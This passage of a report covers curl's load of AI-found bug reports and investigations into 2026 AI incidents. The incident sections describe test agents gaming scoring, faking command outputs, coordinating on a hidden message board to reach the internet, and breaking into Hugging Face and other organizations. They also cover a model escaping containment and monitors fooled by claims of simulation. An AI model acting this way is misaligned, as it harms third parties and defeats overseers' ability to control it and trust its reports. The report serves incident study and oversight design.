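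The curl project reacted quickly to a serious report in 2026. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw, found with the OSS Scanner, that could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading data to it. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. The fix came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report. The flaw was curl's first high-severity one since October 2023. An attack would have needed several unlikely conditions to succeed, and an attempt would most likely have caused a crash.

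That case suggests the team could still recognize and prioritize a serious problem after months of heavy load, but it doesn't show how many real flaws the team wrongly rejected. Curl publishes the reports it rejects, so independent experts could recheck a sample from quiet weeks and another from busy ones. They would have to judge both samples by the same standard, because curl has raised its bar for low-severity flaws.

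Losing maintainers would be harder to reverse, because few people know the code well enough to replace them. Stenberg wrote in May that he might have to reduce his hours, but he hasn't described anyone leaving curl because of the reports. Before the July pause, handling vulnerability reports had also delayed work that users value, such as new features and maintenance of neglected parts of the code.

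### Where repairs keep up

Some organizations fix AI-found flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies that used Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 in the three weeks after its launch, compared with 97 known patches in the open-source programme by about the same date. Anthropic says this is largely because companies can fix their own code directly, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

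Those numbers are strong evidence that AI can help repair flaws as well as find them, at least where paid staff can check the result. They don't show how many of the patches were correct or how serious the flaws were. At curl, some patches that came with the November findings were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. The team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems by the time Stenberg wrote about them. The project also uses AI alongside human reviewers to review proposed code, and he says this prevents some new bugs.

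Better reports could save maintainers time too. Stenberg asks reporters to start with a short explanation written by a person, and to include a reproducer and a patch if they can. A patch that is 80% right still helps. This moves some of the work back to the reporters, who can grow in number far more easily than the people who know curl's code.

Limiting submissions protects maintainers but does more harm when the reports are true. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. At that point, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. Slowing down gives maintainers that time, but it leaves the unreported flaws open to anyone else who finds them. Stenberg decided against charging reporters a fee, partly because it would also stop some people with real findings from submitting them.

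More money could pay for more maintainers, and Anthropic has begun to support Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process reports. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying patches. But new maintainers take time to train, so extra money would probably help more next year than during the current surge in reports.

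The companies that use curl have been slow to contribute. During the July pause, a support contract was the only way to get a vulnerability handled, and no new customers signed up. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. Each company may instead have expected to get the fix for free once someone else had paid for it.

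## Investigators and responders after AI incidents

When an AI system causes harm, responders have to notice the harm and stop it, and investigators have to work out what happened. Monitoring software now raises alerts, and AI models search the records afterwards. But people still decide whether an alert is serious enough to stop a system, what the records mean, and when it is safe to start again.

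### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case began in the summer of 2026 at OpenAI with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for each other on an internal server for software packages, used the server to get online, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

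This timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents misusing the server. On-call staff advise that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests. |
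| 8 July | Agents get online through the rebuilt server. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copy private code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads responders back to ExploitGym. They begin stopping the test five and a half hours later. |
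| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were behind the break-in. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident. |

The first of these alerts came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one team at OpenAI had already seen an agent use the improvised message board and get online without permission. The responders on 27 June also recognized the message board. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or understand why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

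The responders investigated the alerts, so this looks more like a failure of judgment and communication than of attention. It is unclear whether they were also overloaded.

### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account of the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, between 29 July and 16 August, because the company invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data.

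Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, of which about 63,000 were ordinary messages. Reading each ordinary message for ten seconds would have taken 175 hours, and three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180.

The transcripts were much longer, often many millions of tokens each. Even at two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take a person about 100 hours to read, and all 1,300 would take about 65 working years.

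The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold and provided the model credits for free, worth an estimated $400,000. METR took no payment for the work. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators couldn't thoroughly check that either.

Their findings differ from OpenAI's in at least two ways. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. OpenAI also reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of a command, although only in small tests. The two reports may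 be describing different logs. Still, OpenAI's report alone would have given readers a less complete picture.

### How AI analysis could weaken the findings

Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned their reliance on AI could weaken the investigation, and that they gave three main reasons.

The first was ordinary error. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these mistakes and expect that others remain. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

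The AI agents doing the analysis also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

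The third concern was that GPT-5.6 Sol might deliberately deceive the investigators. It was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

The investigators saw the errors and the sympathetic readings directly, but deception is only a possibility they couldn't rule out. Sympathetic readings seem especially harmful to an investigation into motives because they can make bad behaviour look reasonable in every summary, and having the same model read more wouldn't correct that.

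Some of the figures also depend on how the AI counted. The search for faked outputs missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board, so the true number is probably higher than 96. The share of agents interested in tampering with their records was at least 20% under a narrow definition and around 50% under looser ones.

People could check some things with a small sample. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of activity on the board. This is good evidence that few agents were missing, but it can't show whether the AI understood what the agents were doing.

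### Stopping the systems and starting them again

OpenAI began its response by blocking ExploitGym on 20 July and pausing its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down every job that used the family of research models behind most of the attack. But on 29 July staff found and shut down another version, which suggests that OpenAI didn't have a complete list of what was running.

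Shutting everything down quickly left OpenAI with a queue of decisions about what could safely resume, and restarting took longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each type of job separately. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. A significant number of jobs were still waiting on 18 August, and safety research had priority for the new environments.

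OpenAI also now uses automated investigators to examine suspicious activity and page people about the most serious cases. If those people can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because on-call staff didn't think stopping it was necessary. The new rule should make a hurried or uncertain responder less dangerous, because uncertainty now leads to a pause.

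OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. It also believes the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The second estimate comes from looking back at a known case, so it may not predict how well the system will detect an unfamiliar one.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company had to stop again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

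OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs, on its *Safety* news page on 9 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that by 18 November the company could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that a halt was automatic if monitoring found that a model had reached the internet. Monitoring now covers all of OpenAI's internal uses of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

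A 35-second stop is a big improvement, but it starts only when someone orders it. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem, and responders then have another 30 minutes to decide. In the slowest case that meets both targets, alerting and deciding take an hour, and the stop itself takes about 1% of the total time. The automatic halt avoids this delay for one clear-cut violation. It would be harder to automate decisions like the one on 27 June, when responders knew what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered.

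### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own cyber tests on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three similar cases, in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything.

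The incidents went unnoticed for up to three months, even though finding them took only a day. Anthropic had mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of test transcripts after the tests had run, and neither it nor the outside company that built the tests knew the test machines were connected to the internet. Machines had produced more records than anyone was examining, so the people who could have acted never got an alert, rather than missing one in a long queue.

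The July review covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI search, which missed one set. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found that the runs in this set had also had internet access. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. A person spending five minutes on each of those would need more than 380 working years to read them all.

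Anthropic reported in September that the wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of the search. A search that catches only 80% of such incidents would still have a 41% chance of finding all four.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because Claude's written reasoning referred to the internet as a simulation. By September, the company had instead concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote, and that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited the first analysis.

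That is fairly direct evidence that haste made an investigation worse, although Anthropic also used more methods the second time. For example, it reran parts of the transcripts with clearer signs that the systems were real, to see whether Claude would stop. The quick disclosure also had benefits, because the organizations Anthropic could reach learned about the break-ins within days of their discovery. A company can reduce the conflict between speed and accuracy by publishing the facts it has early and waiting to judge the cause.

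One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, made a mistake similar to one in the METR investigation. In a test, it missed the most worrying incident because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulated environment. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Models from two companies have now shown the same weakness as reviewers, so the problem is less likely to be specific to GPT-5.6 Sol.

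### What alert fatigue does

Organizations usually watch for attacks through a security operations centre, where analysts triage alerts from monitoring software. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the security vendor Vectra AI, which found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% to be false positives.

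On those figures, about 760 alerts a day are genuine. If teams ignored alerts at random, they would miss about 510 of the genuine ones. The real number is probably much lower, because analysts learn which alerts are usually harmless and skip those first. Vectra AI sells security tools, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

Skipping familiar alerts saves time but makes it easy to miss the rare one that matters, as with agents' permission requests. Conklin and colleagues cite hospital studies in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid and intensive care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day. Research on hospital alarms has also measured slower responses to real events after many false alarms. This is stronger evidence of worse performance than the security figures, because counts of unanswered alerts don't show how many attacks responders missed.

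In the spring of 2026, automated checks at Anthropic flagged training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and a person had to judge each flag. The number of problems started to outpace the company's ability to deal with them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't attribute these mistakes to overload, though both occurred in the same review process.

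The company responded by freezing changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after repairs. The pause gave reviewers time to catch up, which would have been hard while new environments kept arriving.

OpenAI's pause rule could have the same problem. Suppose monitors check a million agent runs a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000 for human review. At half an hour each, those 100 false alerts would take 50 hours, or more than six people's full working days. Every alert that responders can't resolve also stops somebody's research. Responders would have good reason to dismiss alerts quickly, so the rule's safety depends heavily on keeping false alerts rare.

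AI might help by gathering the information an analyst needs. Conklin and colleagues describe a long-running study of analysts who used language models in a working security centre. The analysts mostly used the models to make sense of events and add context, and made the final decisions themselves. The study recommended that tools show analysts evidence instead of instructions. It provides evidence about how analysts work with the tools, but doesn't establish that they miss fewer attacks when using them.

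Conklin and colleagues also propose submarine software that would estimate how busy the crew is from signals such as the boat's depth and the number of nearby vessels, then hold back minor alerts at demanding moments. It would still send people some of the alerts it had handled, to keep them in practice. Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that these signals predict how well people review alerts, but nobody has tested this yet. The software could also lead crews to trust it too much.

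### When incidents arrive in bursts

Major incidents are infrequent, so planning for them is harder than keeping some slack in a review queue that receives alerts every day. Suppose four investigators can do 20 days' work a week and routine cases need 12, leaving 8 days spare. An incident that adds 300 days' work would take them more than 37 weeks to clear. To clear it in two weeks, the organization would need about 33 investigators, and most of them would have little to do in a normal week.

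The delay can also do more harm here than elsewhere. Responders have to act while the system is still running, and affected organizations may need to change passwords or remove an intruder immediately. If a company waits for an investigation before it restarts training, expensive computers can sit idle, which gives managers a strong reason to hurry the investigators. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* includes investigations of misalignment incidents in its early guidelines, so these investigations could hold up training more often.

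Bursts can also hit several organizations at once. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to start its own search, and AISI reported another incident on 4 August. On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Four days later, another OpenAI model got out of its environment. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four. When companies need the same few outside experts at the same time, each has less chance of borrowing help from the others.

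Companies can prepare for AI incidents by training staff who normally do other work to help investigate them. In spring 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Those engineers were strengthening defences, not investigating an incident, but the move shows that a large company can reassign people quickly if it is willing to delay other work. Staff reassigned to an investigation would still need practice to read agent transcripts well.

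Pausing the systems also helps, since it stops new damage while people work through the old records. OpenAI's pauses did this, but they also set back its research considerably. A company that can stop just the affected jobs will probably find it easier to pause early than one that has to shut down nearly everything.

### AI investigators and independence

AI investigators are unusually well suited to short bursts of work, because an organization can run thousands of them for a few days and then stop paying. At OpenAI, they let three people study more records than they could have read themselves in a lifetime. Wijk and colleagues say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI. Human investigators working alone would have had to ignore most of the evidence, which could have been more misleading than an imperfect AI summary.

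The arrangement also gave OpenAI, the company under investigation, a lot of control. It supplied the records and the model that read them, and its usage limits determined how fast the model could work. At first, the model's cyber safeguards interfered with the analysis, and the investigators needed OpenAI to provide a version without them. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's cooperation, and there is no evidence that it used this control to influence the findings, but readers have to trust that it didn't.

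Investigators would reduce this dependence by using a model from another developer, which wouldn't have taken part in the incident. OpenAI might reasonably object to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. Investigators could instead run a model with downloadable weights on machines they control, although it might be less capable. Either model could reread a sample of the transcripts, and people could then examine the passages where it disagrees with the first model. This wouldn't catch mistakes that both models make, such as accepting an agent's own account of its behaviour. To find those, investigators could plant deceptions in the transcripts and check whether the models detect them, just as planted faults can be used to test code reviewers.

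The terms of access probably limited the investigation's independence more than the choice of model did. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the published report. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to prevent another incident. As a result, there is no independent account of the decision to let the test continue on 27 June. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they made some judgment calls in drafting and editing partly because they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

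METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the OpenAI agreement. It initially lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. METR also wants investigators to be able to search training data for signs of how often similar incidents happened during training, according to The Decoder. The OpenAI agreement did not cover how the agents' behaviour had developed in training.
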